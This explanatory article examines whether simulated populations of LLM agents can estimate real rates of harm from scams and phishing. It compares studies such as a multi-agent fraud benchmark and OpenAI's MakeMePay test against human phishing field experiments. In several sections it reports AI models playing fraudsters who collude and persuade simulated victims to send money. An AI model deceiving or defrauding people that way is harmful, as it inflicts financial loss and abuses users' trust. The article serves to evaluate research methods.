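# Can simulated populations of AI agents estimate real-world rates of harm?

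## What a harm rate is, and what a simulation can claim about it

Researchers in computer science, security and the social sciences now build simulated societies in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, plays every inhabitant. Some use these societies to study harm. They expose the inhabitants to scam messages, false news or a risky chatbot, count how many are harmed, and publish the result as a percentage. It looks like a figure from a fraud survey or disease surveillance. How far anyone should trust it as an estimate for real people depends on how it was produced and what they want to conclude from it.

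### The parts of a harm rate

A harm rate is the share of a defined population that suffers a defined harm in a defined period. Epidemiologists call this the incidence proportion, or attack rate, and *Lesson 3*, a unit on risk from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, includes it among the standard measures. In a teaching example from the University of Washington, 17 out of 100 people catch pneumonia over two years, so the two-year rate is 0.17, or 17%. The period matters as much as the count, because 17% in a week would be far more serious than 17% over two years.

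A fraud rate is harder to define than a pneumonia rate. The numerator can count people or incidents, and these counts differ because some people lose money more than once. BBB Institute's *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report* (2026) draws on a website where Americans and Canadians report scams. In its survey of people who had filed reports, 14.7% had lost money at least three times. The numerator also depends on what counts as harm. In the same survey, 28.7% said the scam had affected their mental health, which a definition limited to lost money would leave out. The denominator could be all adults, adults who received a scam message, or the few who reported one, so the same hundred victims could give three very different rates.

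A harm rate depends on exposure and susceptibility. Exposure is how often people meet the threat, such as how many scam messages they receive in a year. Susceptibility is the probability that a person who meets the threat comes to harm. It usually has two stages, because a first mistake (clicking a link, answering a call) doesn't always lead to a loss. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) compares people who lost money to scams with people who didn't. Of the 1,408 people surveyed, all of whom had reported a scam, 47% never engaged with the scammer, 30% engaged but lost no money, and 23% lost money, according to BBB's (2019) summary. So about 53% made the first mistake, and about 43% of those lost money. A simulation that counted everyone who engaged with a scammer as a victim would more than double the rate of loss.

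The pieces fit together by simple arithmetic. Suppose a person receives n scam messages a year, has a chance c of making a first mistake with each one, and a chance l that the mistake turns into a loss. If the messages are independent of one another, the yearly harm rate is

H = 1 − (1 − c × l)ⁿ

which is close to n × c × l when the result is small. With invented values of 20 messages, a 2% chance of a click and a 5% chance that a click costs money, H comes to about 2%. Double all three inputs and it rises to nearly 15%. Modest errors in each part can therefore multiply into a large one. They can also cancel, so that a simulation with twice the real exposure and half the real susceptibility lands on the right total, and then goes wrong the moment a spam filter changes one and not the other.

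The formula also assumes that everyone is equally susceptible. Suppose instead that 1% of people have a 10% chance of losing money to each message and the other 99% are immune. Exposure and average susceptibility are the same as before, but only about 0.9% of the population loses money during the year, because the same people lose repeatedly. A simulation has to get the spread of susceptibility right as well as its average, and simulated people tend to differ from one another less than real people do.

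BBB Institute applies a similar split to real reports. Its risk index multiplies a scam's share of all reports (its measure of exposure) by the share of those reports that include a loss (susceptibility) and by the size of the median loss relative to the median for all scams, then scales the result by 1,000. Two entries for 2025 show how differently scams can be built:

| Scam type | Share of all reports | Reports with a loss | Median loss | Risk index |
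|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment and cryptocurrency | 1.4% | 77.4% | $5,000 | 564.7 |
| Phishing and social engineering | 18.2% | 6.6% | $325 | 41.8 |

The two scams produce almost the same number of reports with a loss, each a little over 1% of the total (the product of the first two columns). Nearly all of the thirteenfold gap in the index comes from the size of the losses.

These figures describe people who filed reports, not the whole population. BBB Institute warns that the share of people who report a scam may not match the share whom scammers targeted. Its susceptibility column has a similar problem, because people who lost money have more reason to report. For online purchase scams, 89.3% of reports include a loss, but nine in ten people who come across a fake shop probably do not buy something from it. Most buyers probably discover the fraud only after paying, and people who leave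 without buying probably never know there was anything to report.

### From hand-written rules to personas

Suppose a scammer texts all thousand residents of a town on the same morning, claiming that a parcel is waiting and a small customs fee is due. Someone wants to know how many residents will pay.

One way to find out without sending it is to build an agent-based model, a simulation in which many agents follow behavioural rules and interact, producing population-level results. The modeller writes the rules by hand. For example, an agent expecting a parcel pays with a probability of 10%, an agent who recognises the fraud warns two neighbours, and an agent who has heard a warning never pays. The computer simulates the morning and counts the payments. Simulating the interactions is useful because warnings can spread faster or slower than the modeller would have guessed from any single rule.

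An LLM agent is a simulated individual whose choices come from a large language model instead of those hand-written rules. The modeller gives the model a persona to act from, such as a 58-year-old bus driver who lives alone, shops online and is waiting for a pair of shoes. The model is then shown the text message and writes what the bus driver does next. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, note that personas range from a few crude demographic variables to rich personal narratives. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) also distinguishes invented personas that stand for a general population from personas that researchers build from what they already know about a particular individual.

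*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an LLM agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary computer code that assembles each prompt, processes the answer and keeps track of what has happened. In the imaginary town, the harness delivers the text message, records whether the bus driver paid, and passes any warning to the neighbours. This matters for the harm rate because only the susceptibility comes from the model. The researcher sets the exposure in the harness, in this case one message for every inhabitant.

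Suppose 80 of the thousand agents pay. That 8% rate describes the simulated town, and its external validity is the degree to which it also holds in the real population of interest. It might not hold for many reasons. For example, real recipients see the text while cooking or driving, or don't see it at all, whereas the agent has nothing to attend to except a parcel, a fee and a request to decide. Li and colleagues make the related point that security decisions in general are usually secondary to whatever people are trying to do, and that the threats are abstract or invisible.

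### Level, effect and ranking

People make different kinds of claims based on a figure like that 8%, and some require much more from the simulation than others. A level claim is about how large a rate is, for example that 8% of people would pay. An effect claim is about how much an intervention changes the rate, for example that a warning from the phone company would halve it. A ranking claim is about which of several threats is worse.

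In an invented example, 2% of people lose money to fake parcel texts in a year and 1% lose money to fake job offers, but a simulation estimates 20% and 10%. The simulation gets the ranking and the ratio right, but both rates are ten times too high. An agency could use it to decide which scam to warn about first, but if it used the simulation to budget for the number of victims, it would prepare for ten times too many.

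Effect claims fall in between. If a warning halves the parcel rate both in the simulation and in reality, the simulation gets the relative effect right. But it overstates the absolute effect tenfold, because the simulated warning saves ten people in every hundred and the real one saves one. Anyone weighing the warning's cost against its benefit needs the absolute effect, which can't be estimated without the right level.

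A simulation can rank threats correctly even when its rates are wrong, but not always. The order survived in the example because the simulation exaggerated both threats equally. If it had exaggerated the parcel texts tenfold and the job offers thirtyfold, it would have returned 20% and 30% and wrongly ranked the job offers first. With a true ratio of two to one, the order flips when the simulation exaggerates the smaller threat more than twice as much as the larger one. The order also depends on what is measured. In the BBB Institute data, phishing is far ahead of investment scams by number of reports, roughly level with them by number of reports involving a loss, and far behind once the amount lost is taken into account.

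### Why anyone would simulate harm

Researchers mostly can't run a scam to learn how many people fall for it, because no ethics board would approve emptying people's bank accounts. Milder field studies are possible, but they take time and money and can only test threats that somebody has already recognised. Records come later still. BBB Institute describes a newer kind of job scam in which scammers first pay victims for small online tasks, such as posting product reviews, and then tell them to deposit their own money to get their earnings. Nobody could have used records to estimate how susceptible people were to this scam until enough of them had lost money to it.

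Product designers face a similar problem because they want to know about risks before release. According to Li and colleagues, the usual tools (checklists, threat modelling, privacy impact assessments) depend heavily on the assessor's knowledge, take a lot of work, and are hard to scale.

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the broadest case for simulation in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They mean simulations whose output researchers could treat as if it were behavioural data from human subjects. The advantages they list are lower cost, easier sampling, and the chance to explore studies that would be impossible with people, such as large-scale policy changes. For now, they claim only that "LLM social simulations can already be used for pilot and exploratory studies", with wider use perhaps possible soon. A false alarm in a pilot does little harm, because a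 study with real people follows. Complete studies without human subjects are a later ambition. Where a study would be impossible with people, they suggest testing individual components of the simulated system on people as a partial check. This suits harm rates, because an experimenter can measure clicks on a harmless imitation of a scam even where measuring losses is out of the question.

Anthis and colleagues have real evidence for their position. The largest test they cite, by Hewitt and colleagues in 2024, covered 70 preregistered experiments on representative US samples. GPT-4's predictions of the experimental effects scored 91% on a correlation measure adjusted for measurement error, while laypeople's predictions scored 84%. This impressive result supports claims about which effects are larger than others. It gives much weaker support to claims about absolute levels, because multiplying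 every prediction by ten would leave the correlation unchanged. A high score is therefore compatible with the tenfold error in the parcel example. The other result they rely on is about survey answers. Agents that Park and colleagues built from interviews with 1,052 people predicted the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did. However, answering a questionnaire is different from deciding what to do when a convincing stranger asks for money.

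Asadi, Appiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Building Behavioral Testbeds for Security and Privacy*, propose using LLM personas as "crash dummies", an image they credit to a 2007 paper by John Bowles. They collected 128 personas from 35 articles, including ordinary users, attackers and security practitioners, and plan to run them through standard situations such as receiving a phishing email (a message that imitates a trusted sender to steal information). They intend to score how closely each agent sticks to its persona, how varied the agents' actions are, and how many vulnerabilities the agents find compared with three human analysts.

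None of those scores compares the agents with the behaviour of real users. The fidelity score, for instance, compares the traits in the persona's description with those a language model infers from the agent's actions, so an agent could match its description perfectly even if that description resembled no real person. Asadi and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and offer their findings as "insights for expert review rather than definitive predictions". The crash-test metaphor fits that limited claim. A crash test shows engineers where the frame buckles, but to estimate road deaths per year they would also need to know how often people crash and at what speed.

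A simulated rate would be most useful for a new threat with no record, but nobody has yet been able to check one in that situation. Anthis and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem when they list generalization, meaning accuracy in situations unlike those scientists have already studied, among the five challenges the method still has to meet.

### Patterns or proportions

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that the main purpose of social simulation is to explain collective patterns, build theories and suggest hypotheses, rather than to replicate a society in fine detail or predict its future. They would therefore not claim from a simulation that 8% of a town will pay. Their example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 work, in which a few simple rules about neighbours were enough to produce segregated neighbourhoods. This explained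 something about many real cities without reproducing any of them.

Wu and colleagues argue that pursuing an exact copy in any simulation means adding parameters and assumptions until the model fits its data too closely and nobody can check it. They also describe two problems specific to language models. When a model "predicts" a past event, the outcome could already be in its training data, so the result may not be a prediction. LLM agents also behave too much alike, which distorts proportions even when the broad picture is right. In their example, each player picks a number and tries to hit two-thirds of the average pick. GPT-4 reproduced the popular human choices of 33, 50 and 66, but produced far fewer of the numbers in between. A researcher could correctly conclude from these results that players cluster at a few values, but would get the share of players at each value wrong.

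They therefore sort claims by how well a simulation can support them. Qualitative claims about a group are the safest. Quantitative claims about a group, such as precise frequencies and proportions, may be unreliable even when the qualitative pattern holds, and the paths of individual agents deserve still less weight. A harm rate is a proportion, so a claim about its level may be unreliable. Claims about the direction of an effect, or about a ranking with wide gaps, are more likely to hold. Li and colleagues take a similar view of simulations in security and privacy. They think simulations may be good enough for brainstorming what could go wrong, but that current methods are not reliably accurate enough to estimate adoption rates or effect sizes.

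Wu and colleagues restrict claims to qualitative patterns only when the agents vary too little, so a simulation that matched human variance could in principle support claims beyond these patterns. Of the 21 LLM-based studies they reviewed, 14 compared their results with some real-world benchmark and nine of those also checked the variance, but none explicitly claimed to match human variance.

A pattern may be enough for a social scientist, but a bank or regulator deciding how much to set aside for fraud victims needs the number itself. Wu and colleagues do not show that such a number is impossible to estimate. But by their argument, whoever publishes one must show that it is accurate, and a plausible-looking pattern is not enough evidence of that.

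## How a simulated population produces a fraud rate

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes MultiAgentFinancialFraudBench, a simulated social media platform where a team of fraudsters tries to take money from ordinary users. Language models play both the fraudsters and the users. The setup is similar to the imaginary town of the parcel text, but larger. One of its main outputs is the percentage of users who lose money. The researchers published their prompts and settings, so readers can trace that percentage back to the choices behind it.

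### From personas to transfers

The standard run has 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters. Each agent has a gender, an age, and scores on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The personality scores come from normal distributions. Ages come from a uniform distribution between 18 and 65, so a 64-year-old is as likely as a 30-year-old. A single model, Qwen-2.5-32B, plays all the ordinary users, except in tests that change this.

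The run starts with 140 fraudulent posts from a collection of 2,800. To build the collection, Ren and colleagues took a taxonomy of fraud from Stanford, had the model DeepSeek-V3 write posts for 119 narrow scenarios, and kept 100 posts for each of 28 broader types. Including the same number of each type gives good variety but poorly reflects how often people encounter each one. For example, investment fraud makes up about 11% of the posts, far more than the 1.4% of reports that involved investment and cryptocurrency scams in BBB Institute's 2025 data, though reports are an imperfect measure of exposure.

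The platform runs on OASIS, an existing simulator of social media, to which Ren and colleagues added private messages. At each time step, a recommender system chooses posts for every agent, favouring those that match the agent's interests, are recent, or come from accounts with many followers. The model playing the agent then receives the persona, a memory of earlier events, the posts, any private messages and a list of permitted actions. An ordinary user can like, comment, follow, message someone, click a link, hand over personal information, transfer money or do nothing. The published instructions for ordinary users describe doing nothing as the usual choice and do not mention fraud. The fraudsters have a different prompt, which gives them the shared goal of getting as many users as possible to transfer money.

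The simulation's settings therefore determine much of the users' exposure to fraud. One in eleven accounts belongs to a single fraud team, every agent acts at every step, and any two agents have a 10% chance of being connected. The users' susceptibility to fraud depends on what Qwen-2.5-32B writes when it plays a user.

### Two measures of success

Ren and colleagues report two rates:

R_conv = private conversations that end in fraud ÷ all private conversations between fraudsters and ordinary users

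R_pop = ordinary users defrauded ÷ all ordinary users

The conversation rate, R_conv, measures susceptibility only among users who are already talking to a fraudster in private. The population rate, R_pop, is the harm rate, and it also depends on how many users the fraudsters reach. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing the fraudsters, 64.0% of conversations ended in fraud and 17% of users lost money. With DeepSeek-R1, the conversation rate was slightly lower, at 60.2%, but 41% of users lost money. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to DeepSeek-R1's greater public activity, which put its posts in front of more people.

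Some of the pairs are hard to reconcile. With Llama-3.1-70B as the fraudster, no private conversation ended in fraud, yet two users (2%) were victims. Perhaps they responded to a public post without any conversation, or the two rates were counted differently.

A simulation step doesn't correspond to an hour or a day, so nobody can convert R_pop into the yearly rate that a fraud survey might give. R_pop also depends heavily on the number of steps. In one test it rose from 13% at step 50 to 18% at step 100. In a version ten times larger, with 1,000 ordinary users and 100 fraudsters, it rose from 7.4% to 16.5%. Ren and colleagues conclude that scale affects the speed of the harm more than its eventual extent, but both rates were still rising when the test stopped, so the eventual extent is unknown.

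R_pop also ignores the size of the loss. A user who sends one dollar counts the same as a user who empties an account.

### How far the settings move the rate

Ren and colleagues varied several parts of the simulation, which makes their work unusually informative about where such a percentage comes from.

| What changed | Population rate | Conversation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model playing the fraudsters: Llama-3.1-70B, then DeepSeek-R1 | 2%, 41% | 0%, 60.2% |
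| Private coordination among DeepSeek-R1 fraudsters: on, then off | 41%, 17% | 60.2%, 35.0% |
| Model playing the ordinary users: Qwen-2.5-32B, Qwen-2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 | 11%, 4%, 1% | 45.8%, 9.8%, 0% |
| Ordinary users per fraudster: 10, 20, 50 | 12%, 7.5%, 1.4% | 45.8%, 45.2%, 20.6% |

Changing the fraudster model should change the fraud rate, since more skilled fraudsters presumably take money from more people. The range from 2% to 41% shows differences between the fraudster models, all from 2024 and 2025, and Ren and colleagues present it that way.

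The third row is a bigger problem for estimating harm to people. The fraud rate fell from 11% to 1% when a different model played the ordinary users, even though the fraudsters stayed the same. Ren and colleagues read this as evidence that stronger models resist fraud better, which is a reasonable conclusion about models. But the benchmark doesn't show which of the three models pays fraudsters as often as people do, so there is no way to choose an estimate of human harm within that elevenfold range. If the pattern continues, rerunning the test with a stronger model would produce an even lower rate without any change in how careful real people are.

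The fraud rate in the last row falls partly because the victims are divided by a larger number of users. Ren and colleagues kept the fraud team at ten and increased the number of ordinary users from 100 to 200 to 500. The percentages correspond to 12, 15 and 7 victims. In the first step, the rate fell by more than a third even though the number of victims rose, because the number of ordinary users doubled. The number of victims fell only in the second step. Ren and colleagues describe their ratios as realistic, but they give no count of fraudsters on a real platform, and the rate depends heavily on that count.

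The fraud rate also depends on how long the conversations can run. When Ren and colleagues limited DeepSeek-R1 to 5 rounds of dialogue, 10.8% of conversations ended in fraud. At 20 rounds the rate was 37.3%, and at 40 rounds it was 60.2%, the same as in the main results. Real people can stop answering after the second message, and the benchmark has no data on how often they do.

### One pairing, four rates

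Most of the tests use DeepSeek-V3 as the fraudster and Qwen-2.5-32B as the ordinary users, so the rate for this pairing appears in several tables. It is 11% in the comparisons of models, 12% in the test of ratios, 15% in the tests of protective measures and 18% in the test of scale. The 18% is the rate at step 100, which explains why it differs. Ren and colleagues state no difference in settings among the other three, which all use the same two models with ten fraudsters and a hundred ordinary users.

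The disagreement among the population rates of 11%, 12% and 15% is surprising because the researchers ran every model at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next word, to make the results reproducible. New random personas or a new random network could still change the outcome. But all three rates appear beside the same conversation rate, 45.8%, and three separate runs would be unlikely to match to the decimal. If each victim accounts for one successful conversation, 11 victims in 24 conversations gives 45.8% after rounding, while no whole number of conversations gives that figure with 12 or 15 victims. So some tables may combine a conversation rate from one run with a population rate from another. Claude Sonnet 4's results have a similar mismatch, with a population rate of 17% in the main results but 11% according to the safety score in the appendix.

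A few percentage points matter because some of the effects are small. In one test, Ren and colleagues added warning labels to fraudulent posts and private chats halfway through the run, and the population rate fell from 15% to 10%. If the baseline had been 11%, the same final rate would have meant that the labels protected one user instead of five.

Chance alone could produce differences of this size. If the hundred users were independent of one another, 11 victims would give a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 19%, which includes all four published rates. Chance could also easily explain the drop from 15% to 10%. Two other protective measures had effects too large to attribute to chance. The rate fell from 15% to 3% when a monitoring agent removed accounts that behaved suspiciously, and to 2% when all the ordinary users were encouraged to share warnings.

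Even the interval of 6% to 19% is too narrow, because the users are not independent. They see many of the same posts, deal with the same ten fraudsters, talk to one another, and share one underlying model. Correlation between n users multiplies the variance of the rate by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between two users' outcomes. If ρ were only 0.02, a value invented for illustration, the variance for a hundred users would roughly triple and the interval would widen to about 4% to 26%. A researcher can't estimate the true ρ from a single run, and would have to repeat the whole simulation many times, with new personas and a new network each time, to see how much the rate varies. Those repeats would give a precise rate for a hundred copies of Qwen-2.5-32B, but would not reduce the difference between Qwen-2.5-32B and real people.

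### What Ren and colleagues claim for the number

The researchers mainly ask whether AI agents can collude in fraud, what makes them succeed and what stops them. They do not claim that 11% or 41% of real users would lose money. They subtract the population rate from 1 and use the result as a "safety score" to rank the models that play the fraudsters. The data support a broad ranking, with DeepSeek-R1's population rate far above the rest. However, 12 of the 17 entries in the main results lie between 2% and 6%, and a hundred users are too few to put those in order. The score also depends on which model plays the victims. DeepSeek-V3 would score 0.89 against one set of victims and 0.99 against another.

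They say they designed the threat model so that the simulation would "faithfully mirror real-world conditions", and they conclude that the findings highlight real-world risks. But they don't compare either rate with data on human victims. In their limitations section, they concede that the benchmark may not capture every dimension of real fraud, and they mention the difficulty of simulating people's varied motives. The simulation draws on the real world for its inputs, which are a published taxonomy, a recommender modelled on the one X uses, and the stages of confirmed fraud cases.

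### What other simulated victims know, and when they count as harmed

*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates only the conversation between scammer and victim, without a platform. One model played ScamBot, another played VictimBot, and they exchanged messages for up to ten turns. Eight models took both roles in English and Chinese, which produced 18,648 dialogues across ten types of fraud. Two human annotators checked how each dialogue ended.

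The scam succeeded in 4.1% to 5.4% of dialogues, depending on the language. This is a rate per conversation, so it should be compared with Ren and colleagues' 45.8%, which is about ten times higher, rather than their 11%. The two studies use different models and conversation lengths, and they also set up their victims differently. VictimBot plays an ordinary user who has run into a "potentially suspicious situation", whereas users on the simulated platform get no such hint. Every VictimBot also has the same generic persona, so the victims don't differ in age, experience or financial knowledge.

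The success rate also depends on whether the denominator includes dialogues that broke down. Judging by the shares of the other outcomes, between a fifth and somewhat over a quarter did, mostly because a model's safety rules stopped them. Leaving them out would raise the success rate by roughly a quarter to two-fifths. Yuan and colleagues had already excluded OpenAI's GPT models, which refused to write scam messages at the first turn. They were studying patterns of pressure and resistance within a conversation, and they say that readers should not take the success rates as estimates of how well scams work in the real world.

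Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, come closest to testing a simulation against human records. They used 149 agents to recreate the email traffic of Enron, the American energy company whose internal messages became public after its collapse. They then checked how closely the simulated traffic matched the real emails in who wrote to whom, at what hours, and in what sequences. The match was poor at first. Agents that had only a persona and a history of old emails gradually stopped starting conversations. Inserting real messages from about a tenth of the accounts kept the agents writing, but they then wrote too much, especially when the simulation activated them all at fixed intervals.

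Miao and colleagues solved much of this with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. They fitted it to past emails and used it to set when each agent would wake up. The error in the strength of the daily rhythm fell from 0.58 under the fixed schedule to 0.15. This matters for Ren and colleagues' platform, where every agent acts at every step. If agents there also write and reply too readily, the ordinary users will have more contact with fraudsters than real users would.

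The human data contain no information about victims in the phishing test on the Enron network. In this test, some agents send phishing emails from compromised accounts, and an attack succeeds if the recipient clicks a link or opens an attachment. The recipients' prompt tells them to be mindful of possible phishing. Miao and colleagues added this instruction to represent the caution of real users, but they chose how much caution to prompt, and such wording can change how often agents fall for a message.

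They also report the area under the curve (AUC) instead of a click rate. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen phishing email looks more suspicious to the recipient than a randomly chosen legitimate one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. For the simulated recipients, it was 0.812 when the attacker picked a colleague at random, and it fell to 0.463 for one type of workplace relationship. These results are evidence about which attacks are harder to recognise, but they can't be converted into a share of employees harmed, because recipients who click on nearly everything and recipients who click on almost nothing could have the same AUC.

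Researchers must also decide when a simulated victim counts as harmed. According to Tewari, Arachchilage and colleagues (2026), in *From Trust to Compromise*, earlier simulators looked only at requests for personal information within the chat. Their simulator, PhishSim, counts a compromise when the victim takes a further step outside the conversation, such as entering a password on a malicious site. This is closer to the harm that matters, but that step is also simulated, and the same kind of model decides whether to take it. Tewari and colleagues use these conversations to test a system that detects phishing in real time, which requires realistic attacks more than a realistic rate of compromise.

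### A developer's test with a simulated victim

AI companies have used simulated victims to assess their own products. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, includes a test called MakeMePay, in which one model plays a con artist and another plays the intended victim, or "mark". The mark has just received $100 and has instructions to use it rationally. GPT-4.5 and the models it was compared with each played the con artist in 1,000 conversations, with GPT-4o as the mark.

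GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of its conversations, more than any other model in the comparison. OpenAI's deep research model took the most money, 21% of the total available. GPT-4.5 collected less because it tended to ask for only a few dollars.

The 57% comes from a thousand conversations, so its margin of error is about three percentage points either way, much narrower than a population of a hundred would give. But the figure describes GPT-4o playing someone with an unexpected $100, and OpenAI did not present it as the share of people who would pay. In the same document, OpenAI said it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion, because the real risks also depend on how content is personalised, distributed at scale and presented to people over time. It also said the influence operations it had detected often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which one short conversation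 with a stranger cannot reproduce.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the framework under which the company had reported MakeMePay. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion risks through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The framework therefore no longer calls for a MakeMePay score when OpenAI releases a new model.

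The test is still used elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute has a version, *Make Me Pay*, that works with models from any company and that the institute updated in February 2026. It offers three kinds of mark. The default is cautious and rational. The "guarded" mark is told that the other party will try to deceive it and that it must not give money away for any reason. The "generous" mark is set up to give the money away as soon as possible. Real populations include people like each of the three, and a population's payment rate would depend on the proportion of each, which the test has no data on.

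## What phishing field experiments measure

Many employers send imitation phishing emails to their own staff, which provides data on how often real people fall for this kind of deception. The security team, or a company it hires, writes a harmless email that looks like phishing and sends it on an ordinary working day. Employees usually know that such tests happen, but not which message is the test. A code in each link lets the system log clicks, and anyone who clicks lands on a page that explains the exercise. Some tests add a fake login page and record whether people type anything into it. The main result is the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link.

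Phishing field experiments record what people do while they are busy with something else, so they are a good check on whether simulated people are as susceptible as real ones. But a click rate means little unless we know what the message was and who received it.

### Four large experiments

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested 7,741 employees of a German university to find out whether a language model could automate spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors each email to its recipient. For 3,310 employees, a program searched the web for the person's email address, condensed the results into a profile and wrote an email to match, at about three cents per person. Another 2,166 received a generic password-reset email written by a person, and 2,165 received a generic survey invitation written by GPT-4o. A senior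 researcher personalised emails by hand for the remaining 100, spending seven minutes on each.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, sent one test email to each of 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. They graded the difficulty of 19 emails with the Phish Scale, a method from the US standards agency NIST. On this scale, an email is hard if it contains few warning signs (such as spelling mistakes or odd links) and its story fits the recipient's normal work.

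In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (2024), Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues tested 9,129 employees of a large American university. The test emails appeared to come from inside the organisation, as if an attacker had taken over a colleague's account. One offered a job, one invited people to reserve glasses for a solar eclipse, and one posed as a request from the recipient's supervisor.

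| Experiment | Message | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| | Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| | Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| | Personalised by a person | 24.2% |
| Rozema and Davis | Easy to recognise | 7.0% |
| | Medium | 8.7% |
| | Hard to recognise | 15.0% |
| Bethany and colleagues | Job offer | 4.7% |
| | Eclipse glasses | 8.4% |
| | Request from a supervisor | 21.5% |

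The fourth experiment followed the same people for years. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 test campaigns at an American university between 2016 and 2020, covering 19,341 employees and 192,840 emails. Employees clicked on 12.47% of the emails. In the campaigns that also recorded whether people submitted login details, 2.99% did.

Within a single organisation, the click rate varied by a factor of two to six depending on the message. A workforce's click rate is therefore specific to a particular email or mix of emails. The overall rate at the financial company was 10.4% for a mix in which 46% of the emails were easy and 36% were hard. With only hard emails, it would have been about 15%. Rozema and Davis point out that a company with a target of, say, 2% could reach it by sending easier tests. A researcher could similarly make a simulation match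 a field result by choosing the message after seeing the rate. In a fair comparison, the simulated employees would receive the same emails as the real ones.

More convincing emails drew more clicks in all three experiments in the table, although the click rates for "generic" or "easy" emails differed between experiments. A simulation can therefore be tested on whether it reproduces this ranking. It can also be tested on the effect of training. In Rozema and Davis's experiment, employees who had just completed training clicked on 10.5% of emails and an untrained control group on 9.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. A simulation in which training halved the click rate would conflict with this result.

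### Two problems inside the click rates

Personalisation probably less than doubled the click rate among employees with information online, although Czybik and colleagues conclude that it almost tripled click rates. Their program could only personalise emails for people with information online, so the 3,731 employees without any received generic emails. As a check, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 employees who did have information online. Click rates in the six subgroups of these employees ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, with an unweighted average of about 5.9%, compared with rates of 3.2% and 4.0% among employees without information online. So people with information online seem to click more on any phishing email, which would account for part of the difference between the groups. Each subgroup had only about a hundred people, so the exact effect of personalisation is uncertain.

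The denominators also differ slightly. Czybik and colleagues say they count clicks as a share of delivered emails, but the 10.0% is a share of emails sent, and the share of delivered emails would be 10.4%. The 24.2% for emails personalised by hand comes from 24 clicks among 99 people, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 34%. The 24.2% also reflects only one expert's work.

The second problem is that a logged click may not come from a person. Rozema and Davis warn that security software sometimes opens the links in an email to check them, which the test system counts as a click. If the software opened the link in one of every hundred emails, a true rate of 3% would appear as roughly 4%, an error of a third, while a true rate of 20% would hardly change. These false clicks therefore distort low rates the most, and most of the rates for generic emails are low.

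### Before and after the click

Many recipients never open the email. In the experiment by Bethany and colleagues, only 50.3% did, so the 11.5% who clicked were about 23% of those who opened it. For the supervisor's request, 21.5% of recipients clicked, or about 35% of those who opened it. Email programs don't always report openings correctly, so these figures are approximate.

This matters for simulations because an LLM agent usually reads every message the researcher puts in its prompt. If an agent clicked on 23% of the same emails, it would look twice as gullible as a real employee, because 11.5% of all recipients clicked. Yet its behaviour after opening an email would be about right. The researcher could correct this by making the agent miss half its messages, but would need human data to know that half is the right share.

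Other people click but don't enter any data. Bethany and colleagues recorded that 5.07% of recipients entered data on the fake page, which is 44% of those who clicked. The share of clickers who entered data was about 50% for the supervisor's request but only 23% for the job offer. No fixed factor converts clicks into stolen passwords, because a story that persuades someone to click may not persuade them to enter data. Dividing Hydari and colleagues' 2.99% by their 12.47% would not give a valid conversion rate either, since the 2.99% covers only some of the campaigns.

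### Volunteers, stated intentions and trust

People who sign up for a study often click at much higher rates. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues emailed 112 volunteers at Harvard a fake offer of a $25 Starbucks gift card. An ordinary phishing email drew clicks from 19% to 28% of its group. Emails that followed a set of expert rules called the V-Triad drew clicks from 69% to 79%, and emails that GPT-4 wrote using those rules drew clicks from 43% to 81%.

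The ranges are wide because Heiding and colleagues calculated each rate twice. The lower figure counts the whole group, and the higher one leaves out people who neither clicked nor answered a later survey. This removes only people who didn't click, so it can only raise the rate. In the last group, the rate rose from 43% to 81%.

The volunteers also had reasons to click that an employee at work wouldn't have. They had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, and the researchers had promised them a real gift card for taking part. Anyone who ignored the first email received it again three days later. Each group had about 28 people, so one person's click changed the group's rate by more than three percentage points. The researchers designed the experiment to compare ways of writing phishing emails, and its rates are a poor guide to how often people click at work.

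Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, measured what people said they would do instead of what they did. They showed 180 American workers phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs, and told them in advance that the emails were simulated. For each email, participants chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. They said they would open the link 36.9% of the time. The share rose from 31.9% when the email named only the workplace to 43.0% when it also used the person's name, job, duties, a coworker and a shared project.

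Over a third of the answers were "open the link", even though everyone knew the emails were phishing. Participants were probably judging whether each story would have convinced them, not responding as they would when clearing an inbox. They also had to read every message and couldn't ignore any. Francia and colleagues state that they did not measure actual clicks. They chose a disclosed survey because a field experiment would have meant sending real workplaces deceptive emails about named coworkers.

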